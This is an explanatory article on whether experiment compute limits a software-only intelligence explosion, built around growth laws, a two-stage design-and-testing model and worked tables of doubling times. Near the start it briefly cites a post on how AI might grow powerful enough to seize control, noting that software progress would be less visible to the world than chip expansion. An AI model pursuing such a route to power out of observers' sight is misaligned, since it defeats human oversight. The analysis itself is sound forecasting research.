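# Does the compute needed to test new algorithms prevent a software-only singularity?

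## What is a software-only singularity, and why does software progress need physical compute?

A software-only singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the improved systems do more and better research, and progress keeps accelerating without any additional computer chips. The name comes from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Forethought, a research organisation, calls nearly the same thing a "software intelligence explosion". Eth and Davidson argue at length that it could happen in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

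Software progress is of interest because expanding hardware is slow. More chips eventually require more chip factories, which take a long time to build, while a better training method can run on the chips a company already owns. Greenblatt and Mallen, in an online post about how AI might become powerful enough to seize control, add that a developer who needed far more chip production would depend on many outside firms, and the world would see what was happening. AI companies would probably keep buying chips throughout, but analysts hold hardware fixed to ask how far software would get by itself.

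Software research also uses chips, however. Each new algorithm needs testing, usually by training models with it, and the loop of AI improving AI does not create the computing power for those tests.

### Software, physical compute and effective compute

In this debate, software means everything that improves AI other than more hardware. It includes training algorithms, network architectures, data preparation, and scaffolding, which is the program around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in many steps. Physical compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) for a whole job or operations per second (FLOP/s) for a machine's speed. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. As an illustration, Davidson says one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020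 software.

Suppose a company can use 10^25 FLOP for a training run, and its researchers find a method that matches the old performance with half the operations. The same 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP before. This is a software doubling, an improvement that makes each unit of physical compute twice as effective. Davidson's factor of ten is a little over three such doublings.

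Many improvements let AI systems do things that earlier systems could not, rather than saving operations. Eth and Davidson convert these into the same unit by their effect on research. A gain in capability counts as one doubling if it adds as much to the research output of AI systems as running twice as many copies would. Nobody can measure this effect directly today, and Eth and Davidson admit that the unit is unclear until AI systems can do the research themselves.

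### The feedback loop

People currently supply most of the cognitive labour in AI research, meaning the thinking that goes into it. Better AI therefore adds only modestly to the supply of researchers. Once AI systems can do all of the work, the connection becomes direct:

1. A fixed stock of chips runs a certain number of AI researchers.
2. Those researchers find an improvement that doubles software.
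3. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of more capable ones.
4. The larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

Davidson and Houlden model this loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They assume that cognitive labour grows in proportion to software and that the compute for experiments stays constant.

The first automated workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the compute used for a frontier training run could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, each producing about ten words a second. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But they caution that the first systems to match human experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces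 in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Diminishing returns and the growth law

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software takes more work than the one before. A feedback loop therefore produces acceleration only if the workforce grows faster than the work each doubling requires.

Economists have a standard equation for this contest. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes it from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones and applies it to software:

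growth rate of software = constant × L^λ × S^(−β)

L is research labour and S is the level of software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, measures S in effective FLOP per physical FLOP. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up software progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of software. λ is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is above zero and the workforce is constant, the growth rate falls as software improves.

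The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain that the input has to be cumulative because technology builds on all past effort, so doubling the number of researchers overnight does not double the level of technology by the next morning. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice the input of one hundred.

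Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Labour is then proportional to software, so S can take the place of L in the equation, with any factor of proportion absorbed into the constant:

growth rate of software = constant × S^λ × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, software grows at a steady exponential rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. For instance, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 percent.

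Eth and Davidson make the same point with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of software takes two papers, so it lasts two months. Each doubling also doubles the number of AIs the same chips can run. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen, they last three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling lasts three quarters as long as the last. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

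In the second case, the doubling times (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … months) add up to eight months, so in theory software would become infinitely good after eight months. This is a "singularity" in the literal sense, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Davidson's term for such hyperbolic growth on a fixed stock of compute. Real software would run into physical limits, and r would fall below 1 before it reached them. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also argues that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for an infinite value, which would require the time for each trip around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. The dispute is therefore about a weaker claim, that software progress would keep accelerating over a large range of improvement while physical compute stayed fixed.

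### Fast progress and accelerating progress

Progress accelerates when each step takes less time than the previous step of the same size. Davidson and colleagues give the historical example of world population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Progress can also be very fast without accelerating. Automation might multiply research labour once and so speed up progress, but the feedback loop might be too weak to speed it up further.

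Eth and Davidson calculate how software would progress with r below and above 1 if it were doubling every month when automation arrived. With r = 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider very roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. With r = 3, the doublings would take 19 days, then 12, then under 8, then under 5. In a more extreme case without acceleration, software initially doubles every three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, and the second year about one and a half.

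A burst of progress that size might matter as much to the world as a true singularity, even if it slowed down, because it would start with AI systems that could already do AI research. The r > 1 condition determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how fast it is at the start.

### How researchers test an algorithmic idea

Proposing a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, is cognitive labour. A person can think it up and write the code with almost no FLOP, but an AI researcher would use physical compute even for this, because a model performs about two operations per parameter for every word it generates. AI researchers and their experiments would therefore compete for the same chips.

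Researchers start with small runs, training a small model several times with the old optimiser and several times with the new one because chance affects the results. If the new optimiser does better, they run ablations, which are repeat runs with one component of the idea removed or changed, to find out which part produces the gain. They then do scaled-up runs to see whether the gain survives in larger models. The biggest tests are near-frontier experiments, each of which uses a substantial fraction, such as 1 percent, of the compute of the largest training runs.

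Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. This table uses invented figures that follow that rule of thumb to show how the compute required grows.

| Step | Size of model and data | Runs | Total training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs | 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 10 | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| Ablations | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 12 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
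| Scaled-up runs | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 2 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Near-frontier experiment | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The run in the last row takes about 1 percent of 10^26 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is near the size that Eth and Davidson gave for the largest training runs in early 2025. It takes nearly fifty times as much compute as all the earlier tests combined. Most ideas fail long before this step, and a laboratory may skip it for a promising idea if the smaller runs are convincing enough. Each step also includes evaluation, or running the trained model on test problems, which takes additional FLOP.

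Experiment compute is the physical compute researchers use to run these tests of new ideas. It excludes the compute used for final training runs and serving users. Some ideas need much less of it. Researchers can test a new prompt or scaffold by running an existing model on a set of tasks, because neither changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes, generating the attempts can use a large share of the compute.

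### The sceptic's objection

Machine learning researchers can rarely predict from theory whether one optimiser will beat another in a large model, so they have to train models to find out. Ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips would produce more proposals, but each researcher would have a tenth of the experiment compute, so untested proposals would accumulate. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so researchers may need more tests for each doubling of software efficiency than they did before.

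The growth law above cannot settle this because it has no term for physical compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses essentially the same law and acknowledges that, for simplicity, it leaves out possible bottlenecks from compute and data. The law may also not suit automated research, because economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, while an automated workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that claims about an explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models.

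Eth and Davidson take seriously the objection that some of the progress they credit to researchers may be due to hardware, since their evidence comes from a period when computing power and the number of researchers grew together. One commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's post argues that AI has advanced by scaling up all its inputs together, and that nothing suggests algorithms will start to improve faster than the other inputs grow. Growing hardware may also have kept new ideas easy to find, because each increase in scale let researchers try algorithms that nobody could try before, and a fixed stock of chips would allow no such increases.

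Their main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic progress allowed a laptop to train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. But a GPT-3-sized experiment may reveal little about systems many generations more advanced, and if informative tests have to grow along with the best models, the saving may disappear. Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, which includes the threshold, and put the probability of a software-only singularity between 30 and 60 percent if no one intervenes to prevent it. A single value of r doesn't show the disagreement over experiments. Davidson's two-stage model, in which cognitive labour designs each improvement and physical compute then tests it, makes the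 disagreement explicit: it is about how the compute needed for testing changes from one software doubling to the next.

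## How does the two-stage model of designing and testing algorithms work?

In the two-stage model, adding AI researchers or making them more capable shortens the time needed to design each improvement, but it does not increase the physical compute available for testing it.

### Davidson's argument about experiments

The model formalizes a concern that Davidson discusses in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. His estimates of r may be too high because computing power for experiments grew throughout the periods they cover. His first estimate of r for image-recognition models is 2.9, but the right figure would be 1.45 if a fixed stock of chips would have allowed only half of the improvement.

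Davidson therefore asks how many experiments each software doubling requires. He assumes that the FLOP for an experiment are proportional to the FLOP/s needed to run the system under study, so an improvement that halves the compute needed to run a model also halves the compute needed for each experiment on it. If each doubling requires twice as many experiments as the last, testing for every doubling takes the same amount of physical compute. That amount would fall from one doubling to the next if the number of experiments grew more slowly, and rise if it grew faster.

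He thinks the number is unlikely to grow fast enough to block a singularity in which software only reduces the compute needed for existing abilities. New abilities are a harder case, because experiments on more capable models may still need as much compute. He would be surprised if experiments blocked a software-only singularity in its early stages, but not if they did so after software had improved by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He therefore lowered his probability that one will happen from about 85 to about 70 percent, and its expected length from about five orders of magnitude of software improvement to two or three. These estimates are his judgement and are not based on a calculation of testing time.

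*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on the same framework, lists compute for experiments as one reason the step from full automation to superintelligence might not be very fast. It still estimates that the step would, more likely than not, take less than twelve months. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls limited compute the best objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion.

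### The time for one doubling

Counting FLOP shows whether tests get cheaper, but not how much time they add to each doubling. A short formula gives the time. It is an illustration of the two-stage idea with invented numbers, and not a calculation of Davidson's:

time per software doubling = design work ÷ AI labour + test FLOP ÷ available FLOP/s

Design work is measured in researcher-months, the amount one human researcher does in a month. AI labour is the number of human researchers whose output the AI systems match. If the first doubling takes 1.08 million researcher-months of design, and the chips run AI systems that match 100,000 researchers, design lasts 10.8 months.

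Suppose also that the tests need 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to take about 260 ideas through all four steps in the earlier table, from small runs to a near-frontier experiment. If the chips for experiments perform 10^20 FLOP/s, the tests take 3.2 million seconds, or 1.2 months, and the first doubling takes twelve months in all.

AI labour doubles with each software doubling, and design work grows by an amount that depends on r. If r is 2, a single software doubling requires cumulative research input to grow by a factor of √2, or 1.414. Each doubling then takes 1.414 times as much new design work as the one before. With twice the labour, it takes 1.414 ÷ 2 = 0.707 times as long. In general, if λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers work exactly twice as fast:

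next design time = this design time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The factor is below 1 whenever r is above 1, the same condition as in the growth law. It cannot fall below one half because, as Davidson points out, twice the labour would only halve the time even if the second doubling took no more work than the first.

The second term of the formula contains no AI labour. If every doubling needs the same amount of test FLOP, as it does when Davidson's two changes cancel, testing takes 1.2 months every time.

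In this formula, r describes only design work. Davidson's r covers all software research, and he lowers his estimate from 3 to 2 to account for experiments. Using that 2 in the design term and then adding a testing stage would count the experiments twice. The example uses 2 only because it is a convenient number.

### A worked example

| Software doubling | AI labour (researchers) | Design (months) | Testing (months) | Total (months) | Share of time spent on testing |
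|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12.0 | 10% |
| 2nd | 200,000 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 14% |
| 3rd | 400,000 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 18% |
| 4th | 800,000 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 24% |
| 5th | 1.6 million | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 6th | 3.2 million | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 39% |
| 7th | 6.4 million | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 47% |

Without testing, infinitely many doublings would take about 37 months. With testing, the AI researchers have just finished the fifth doubling after those 37 months, and software is 32 times as good as at the start. All seven doublings take 42 months.

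Each doubling in the table takes less time than the one before, but the reductions shrink. The second doubling is 3.2 months shorter than the first, while the seventh is only about half a month shorter than the sixth. Doubling times approach 1.2 months without reaching it. The fourteenth doubling would take about 1.3 months, which is nine times as fast as the first, and software would by then be more than 8,000 times as good as at the start. At the limit, growth is exponential, with ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, every year.

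A lower λ delays the approach to the limit but doesn't change the limit itself. Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two thirds. With the same r of 2, design times would then fall by a factor of 0.79 per doubling rather than 0.71, and without testing they would total 52 months rather than 37. Testing would still take 1.2 months per doubling.

### The maximum speed

The maximum speed is how many times faster than today software could improve with unlimited cognitive labour and today's compute. If the first row of the table represents today's pace, unlimited labour would cut the time from 12 months to 1.2, so the maximum speed is 10. It equals one divided by the share of today's time that goes to testing, so it would be 100 if testing took 1 percent of the time and 2 if testing took half. The same arithmetic appears in Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a program can run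 when only part of it can use additional processors.

The share is hard to measure. Davidson suggests that the split of laboratories' spending between compute and talent could indicate how much of software research is done by physical compute. One problem, he notes, is that laboratories use the same chips to develop and run their AI systems. Another is that a share of spending isn't a share of time, since an expensive test may take only a few days.

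The limit matters most if automation adds a great deal of labour at once. In a scenario without compute bottlenecks, Davidson supposes that software now doubles about every two years with some 20,000 good researchers, and that ten million AI researchers take over. He concludes that the first doubling could take less than a day. (He divides by 10,000 researchers at this step; with 20,000, it would be about a day and a half.)

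If testing accounted for a tenth of those two years, ten million AI researchers would finish the design in little more than a day, but the tests would still last 73 days. Software would improve about ten times as fast as today, rather than 500 times. After that one jump, the pace would hold steady, because the first automated workforce would already be close to the maximum speed and the feedback loop could add almost nothing.

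### Stages that overlap

So far the researchers have waited for the tests of one improvement to end before they designed the next. A laboratory would probably try to do both at once, with researchers designing the next improvement while the chips test the last one. The slower stage then sets the pace:

time per software doubling = the larger of design time and test time

In the worked example, design is the slower stage for the first seven doublings, which take 10.8, 7.6, 5.4, 3.8, 2.7, 1.9 and 1.4 months. The eighth requires less than a month of design, so testing becomes the slower stage, and every later doubling takes 1.2 months. The first seven take about 35 months including the final test, compared with 42 months if the two stages ran one after the other.

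The limit is the same in both versions, but when designing and testing happen in sequence, testing slows every doubling and the acceleration fades gradually. When they overlap, testing has no effect on the pace for seven doublings and then stops the acceleration altogether. Early acceleration would therefore be poor evidence that experiments will not become a bottleneck later.

The time for any single doubling differs by at most a factor of two between the two versions, because the sum of two times is at most twice the larger one. Real research would fall in between. The overlapping version is slightly too fast, because researchers designing the next improvement can't yet use the one still being tested.

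### What the model leaves out

A test in this model only confirms or rejects a finished design. Real experiments also show researchers what to try next. An ablation that traces a gain to one component can save months of work on the others, so experiments produce some of the progress that the formula attributes to thinking. This also makes it harder to design and test at the same time, because researchers cannot start on a design that depends on a result they do not have yet. However, researchers with time to spare can plan tests that reveal more per FLOP, so testing time may depend partly on cognitive labour.

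The formula also assumes that AI researchers and tests run on separate chips. Suppose each group has half the chips in the worked example. A laboratory that could switch every chip to AI researchers during design, and every chip to experiments during testing, would halve both times, and the limit would be 0.6 months per doubling instead of 1.2. With overlapping stages, a laboratory could approach the same limit by moving chips to testing as better software meant the researchers needed fewer chips. This is a one-time gain that ends when nearly all the chips are running tests.

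Training new AI systems also takes compute. Davidson considers a developer with 1,000 FLOP per period, half for training AI researchers and half for running them. He assumes that doubling the training compute halves the compute a system needs to produce a given result. An improvement then halves the compute needed for both training and running. The developer could train an equally capable system with 250 FLOP and spend 750 on running it, which would produce three times as much research as before. Still spending 500 on training would produce a more capable system and four times as much research. None of the 1,000 FLOP goes to experiments in this case, so all the compute saved by the improvement goes back into research labour. In the two-stage model, that would soon be wasteful, because extra labour doesn't shorten the tests.

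Eth and Davidson treat the time it takes to train new AI systems as a separate possible bottleneck. The formula leaves this time out, because in it AI labour doubles as soon as the tests end. It also doesn't limit how many chips a laboratory can spread one test over. In practice, the steps of a training run have to happen in sequence, so a long run on a large model may take weeks even if most of the chips are available.

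The numbers would not stay constant. Davidson's simplest assumption is that r falls by the same amount with each order of magnitude of software improvement and reaches zero at the physical limits of software. He guesses that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude. If r started at 2, it would be about 1.65 after the seven doublings in the table. Each doubling would then multiply design times by 0.76 instead of 0.71, so the table would change only a little.

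The fixed stock of chips is a bigger simplification. Davidson argues that if software improves much faster than hardware, the stock hardly changes over the relevant period. This holds for the later doublings, which take two or three months each, but not for the first, which takes a year. A laboratory that doubled its experiment compute during that year would cut every later test from 1.2 months to 0.6.

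The model also doesn't represent failed ideas separately. It includes them in the total design work and test FLOP needed for a doubling, which cover every idea that researchers try. Failed ideas use more compute the later researchers discover the failure. With the figures in the earlier table, nine ideas that fail at the ablations add only about 1 percent to the compute that one successful idea uses through the near-frontier experiment. If the same nine ideas fail only at the near-frontier experiment, the total is ten times as large. Testing time would therefore stay at 1.2 months only if the number of these late failures grew no faster than the compute needed for each experiment fell.

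## When would the acceleration last, and when would it be only temporary?

In the worked example, testing takes 1.2 months for every doubling because the required test FLOP never change. Suppose instead that they change by a constant factor e from one doubling to the next. (This e is test-cost growth, and has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms.) On a fixed stock of chips, testing time then changes by the same factor:

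time for doubling n = D × d^(n − 1) + T × e^(n − 1)

D and T are the design and testing times of the first doubling, 10.8 and 1.2 months. The factor d is 2^(1/r − 1), or 0.707 when r is 2, so design time shrinks towards zero whenever r is above 1. Whether the acceleration lasts then depends on e:

- If e is below 1, testing time shrinks too, and progress keeps accelerating until software nears its physical limits.
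- If e is exactly 1, testing time stays constant, and the acceleration fades into steady exponential growth.
- If e is above 1, testing time grows. Progress may speed up at first, while design is the larger part of the work, but later it slows down.

The table continues the example with r at 2 and a different value of e in each column.

| Software doubling | Months if e = 0.8 | Months if e = 1 | Months if e = 1.2 |
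|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 8.6 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 3rd | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 4th | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 5th | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 6th | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 7th | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 8th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 10th | 0.6 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 14th | 0.2 | 1.3 | 13.0 |

The columns barely differ for the first three doublings, so someone watching the early acceleration could not easily tell which case applied.

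With e = 0.8, the design times for all the doublings add up to about 37 months, and testing adds only 6. The infinite series of doublings would therefore finish in about 43 months. Testing still takes longer than design from the nineteenth doubling on, because testing time shrinks by a fifth with each doubling while design time shrinks by almost a third.

An e slightly below 1 would make little practical difference. With e = 0.99, the time per doubling shrinks to zero after 157 months, or about thirteen years, but for most of that period each doubling takes around a month, much as when e is 1. Software would probably reach its limits before anyone could tell the two cases apart.

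### How long a temporary acceleration lasts

With e = 1.2, the sixth doubling is the shortest, at about 4.9 months. It ends 44 months after the start, when software is 64 times as good. Later doublings take longer, but they stay shorter than the original twelve months until the fourteenth. The thirteenth ends nearly eight years after the start, when software is about 8,000 times as good. At the original pace, this improvement would have taken thirteen years.

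For progress to speed up at all, the design time saved on the second doubling must exceed the test time added:

D × (1 − d) > T × (e − 1)

In the example the left side is 3.2 months, so the second doubling is shorter than the first if e is below about 3.6. The acceleration ends when later design and testing times no longer satisfy the same inequality. A larger e brings that moment forward:

| e | Shortest doubling | Its length (months) | Software improvement by its end | Months since the start |
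|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12th | 2.3 | 4,096 times | 55 |
| 1.1 | 9th | 3.2 | 512 times | 52 |
| 1.2 | 6th | 4.9 | 64 times | 44 |
| 1.5 | 4th | 7.9 | 16 times | 37 |
| 2 | 2nd | 10.0 | 4 times | 22 |

The share of time that testing takes at the start also matters. With e = 1.2, if tests took half of the first twelve months instead of a tenth, the second doubling would be the shortest, at 11.4 months, and hardly anyone would notice the acceleration. If tests took 1 percent, progress would speed up until the eleventh doubling, which would take 1.1 months.

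The change from acceleration to slowdown is sharper when the laboratory designs and tests at the same time. With e = 1.2, the fifth doubling is then the shortest, at 2.7 months. The sixth takes 3.0 months, and each one after that takes 20 percent longer than the one before.

### The number of tests and the size of each test

Total test FLOP equal the number of tests multiplied by the FLOP per test. We assume the number of tests grows by a factor of k with each software doubling. The FLOP per test depend on what researchers need to learn from each test.

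Some tests only need a model at a fixed level of capability. For example, researchers may want to know whether a new optimiser can train a model as good as today's with fewer operations. As in Davidson's argument, each software doubling then halves the compute per test, and

e = k/2

Other tests may have to keep up with the largest training run. On a fixed stock of chips, a two-month run that uses all of them performs the same number of operations however good the software is. The model that comes out is better, but the FLOP are the same. A near-frontier experiment that takes 1 percent of that run therefore never gets cheaper, and

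e = k

Eth and Davidson suggest that if the best systems were the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, researchers might have to run experiments the size of GPT-10.

Suppose each doubling takes 60 percent more tests than the last, so that k is 1.6. If tests stay at a fixed capability level, e is 0.8 and the doublings come closer and closer together as they approach month 43, as in the table. If tests are tied to the largest run, e is 1.6. The third doubling is then the shortest, at 8.5 months, and the acceleration ends with software only eight times as good as at the start. The researchers, the chips and the number of tests are the same in both cases.

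The acceleration lasts only if k is below 2 when tests stay at a fixed capability level, or below 1 when they follow the largest run. A k below 1 means each doubling takes fewer tests than the one before. That would be surprising when ideas are getting harder to find, unless AI researchers became much better at choosing which ideas to test.

Nobody has measured k, but a simple assumption is that researchers run a fixed number of tests per unit of design work. Design work grows by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling, so k would also be 2^(1/r), which lies between 1 and 2 for every r above 1. Since k/2 would then always be below 1, tests at a fixed capability level would never prevent a lasting acceleration that r allowed. In the worked example, these tests would take a tenth of the time of every doubling, and the doublings would come closer and closer together, approaching a limit at 41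 months. Tests tied to the largest run would always prevent a lasting acceleration. Under this assumption, when r is above 1, whether the acceleration lasts depends on the size of the tests, and the exact value of r affects only the speed.

Real research would use both kinds of test, but their shares of the compute would change. With each software doubling, the compute needed for tests tied to the largest run doubles relative to the others, whatever k is. If these tests used only a tenth of the test FLOP at the start, they would use more than half by the fifth doubling. In the earlier table of test sizes, one near-frontier experiment already uses about 98 percent of the FLOP needed for a successful idea. A laboratory can therefore avoid the limit only by doing without almost all such experiments, which depends on how well results on small models predict results on large ones.

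If each software doubling cut the FLOP per test by a quarter instead of a half, e would be 0.75k and k would have to stay below 1.33.

### The time to retrain models

A better training method adds to research labour only once someone has trained a new model with it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that training a new state-of-the-art system takes about three months, and they consider this the main time lag in the software feedback loop. Fine-tuning and other improvements to an already trained model take much less time.

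Retraining limits the number of model generations per year, but it doesn't directly limit the number of doublings, because a laboratory can combine several improvements in one training run. If every doubling required its own three-month run, retraining would act like a constant testing time, and doubling times in the example with e = 1 would approach 4.2 months instead of 1.2.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines feedback loops that advance in steps. He compares them to a microphone thirty metres from its loudspeaker, where the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound takes that long to travel back. If each step takes a fixed time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the quantity is still finite on that date, however fast the additions grow.

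Growth can still be faster than exponential when retraining takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose the AI workforce stays the same between training runs, and the growth law from the first section describes what it achieves. After several generations, the software level at the end of each one is roughly proportional to the level at its start raised to the power r. If r is 2 and testing keeps up, each three-month generation would eventually produce about twice as many software doublings as the last. Fixed retraining time is thus a weaker obstacle than fixed testing time, because it rules out infinite growth at a finite date but allows growth to keep accelerating.

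Eth and Davidson argue that training runs would also get shorter. If training became thirty times as efficient, a developer could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into twenty months. If each took 75 percent as long as the one before, they would fit into eight months. A toy model of Davidson's suggests that the step from full automation to strongly superhuman AI would take one to three times as long with retraining as without it.

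Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay a software-only singularity rather than prevent it. This conclusion depends on efficiency gains being large enough to both shorten training runs and improve the AI researchers, because any gain used for one is unavailable for the other. They concede that r might not stay above 1 if every run also had to be shorter than the last.

### Limits to software efficiency

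Even with e below 1, acceleration would eventually end, because only a finite number of different algorithms can run on a given stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve effective compute by about thirteen orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, before it reached its physical limits. They equate this to roughly four advances the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

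Comparing AI training with human learning gives a rough check that some of this room exists. Eth and Davidson use an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and about 10^9 seconds, or thirty years, of learning, which comes to about 10^24 FLOP. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If the first systems to automate AI research need at least that much, their training could become a hundred times as efficient before it matched human learning. The comparison supports two orders of magnitude of improvement, or nearly seven doublings, and more if those systems take much more compute to train. It provides little evidence about the other eleven, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain.

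Acceleration would stop when r fell to 1, well before software reached the limit. If r declines steadily, as Davidson assumes, and the limit is thirteen orders of magnitude away, an r that starts at 2 falls to 1 after six and a half orders of magnitude of progress, or about 22 doublings. An r that starts at 1.2, the central estimate of Davidson and Houlden, falls to 1 after little more than two orders of magnitude, or about seven doublings. A "lasting" acceleration could therefore end after about as much progress as a temporary one with e = 1.2.

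### Growing hardware

The discussion so far applies to a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep growing in practice, which they say makes an intelligence explosion more likely than their fixed-hardware analysis suggests.

There is a simple argument against that step. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If physical compute doubles once a year and software efficiency doubles twice a year, effective compute doubles three times a year. Exponential hardware growth contributes the same one doubling every year, so any acceleration has to come from software. If software progress is slowing down, steady hardware growth can't turn it into a singularity.

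As it stands, the argument is incomplete, because it treats the pace of software as independent of hardware. More chips can run more AI researchers and more tests. With physical compute C in the growth law, and AI systems doing all the research:

growth rate of software = constant × C^λ × S^(λ − β)

If r is below 1, growth in C raises the rate of software progress and growth in S lowers it. The two effects balance when software grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as hardware. With r = 0.75, software would eventually double three times for each doubling of hardware. Progress might accelerate until it reached that pace, but not beyond it. The argument's conclusion therefore still holds, although its reasoning was incomplete.

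The same holds for tests when r and e are both above 1. As hardware grows, each doubling eventually takes as long as hardware takes to grow by the factor e. If experiment compute doubled every year and e were 1.2, doublings would settle at about 3.2 months instead of continuing to lengthen. If e were 1.05, they would settle at about 0.8 months, or about fourteen doublings a year, which is still not a singularity. Hardware growth would not help if laboratories used the new chips for larger training runs and the necessary tests grew in proportion, because each test would then take as long as before.

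The exception is when r or e is exactly 1. Progress on fixed hardware then settles into steady growth, and exponentially growing compute can make it accelerate indefinitely, though without becoming infinite at a finite date. Each of these thresholds is a single point in a wide range of possible values.

A more serious difficulty is that hardware growth might change r. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r for fixed hardware partly because larger machines may make it possible to find new algorithms, so growing hardware might lift r back above 1. But if each software doubling took less time than the last, hardware growing at a steady rate would add less during each one. Hardware growth would have to accelerate too to keep r up this way. Exponential growth in compute can therefore speed up progress and prolong an acceleration, but it can't sustain one indefinitely unless software could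 do so by itself.

Hardware progress could accelerate if AI systems also took over chip design and manufacturing. Davidson and colleagues put the probability of accelerating progress at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent if AI also automates chip design, and 90 percent if AI and robots automate chip production too. These figures assume that regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't get in the way. Better chip designs might add six orders of magnitude to effective compute, and making more chips on Earth might add another five.

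Both are slower than software. Sales of AI chips have recently doubled about once a year, and Davidson and colleagues infer from this that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about twelve months. Building new factories takes years. In the example with e = 1.2, software progress speeds up for 44 months, which is long enough for new chip designs to arrive before it slows down. If automation compressed the same acceleration into a few months, the new chips would come too late to prolong it. If new chips did prolong the acceleration, it would no longer be a software-only singularity.

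### When AI systems automate only part of the research

The two-stage model starts after AI systems have taken over all research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives conditions for lasting acceleration while people still do part of the work. Its model assumes that the numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed and that AI systems can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks they can do, and efficiency is how much they produce per unit of compute on those tasks.

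The tasks are complements, which means that doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another and is below 1 here. Suppose that a 1 percent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. Lasting acceleration then requires both of these to be above 1:

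efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are r applied to the compute that runs AI researchers. Capability returns measure how quickly AI progress raises the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. The lower of the two determines the long-run outcome. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and if it is exactly 1, growth becomes steady. If it is below 1, growth eventually slows, even if it accelerated at first.

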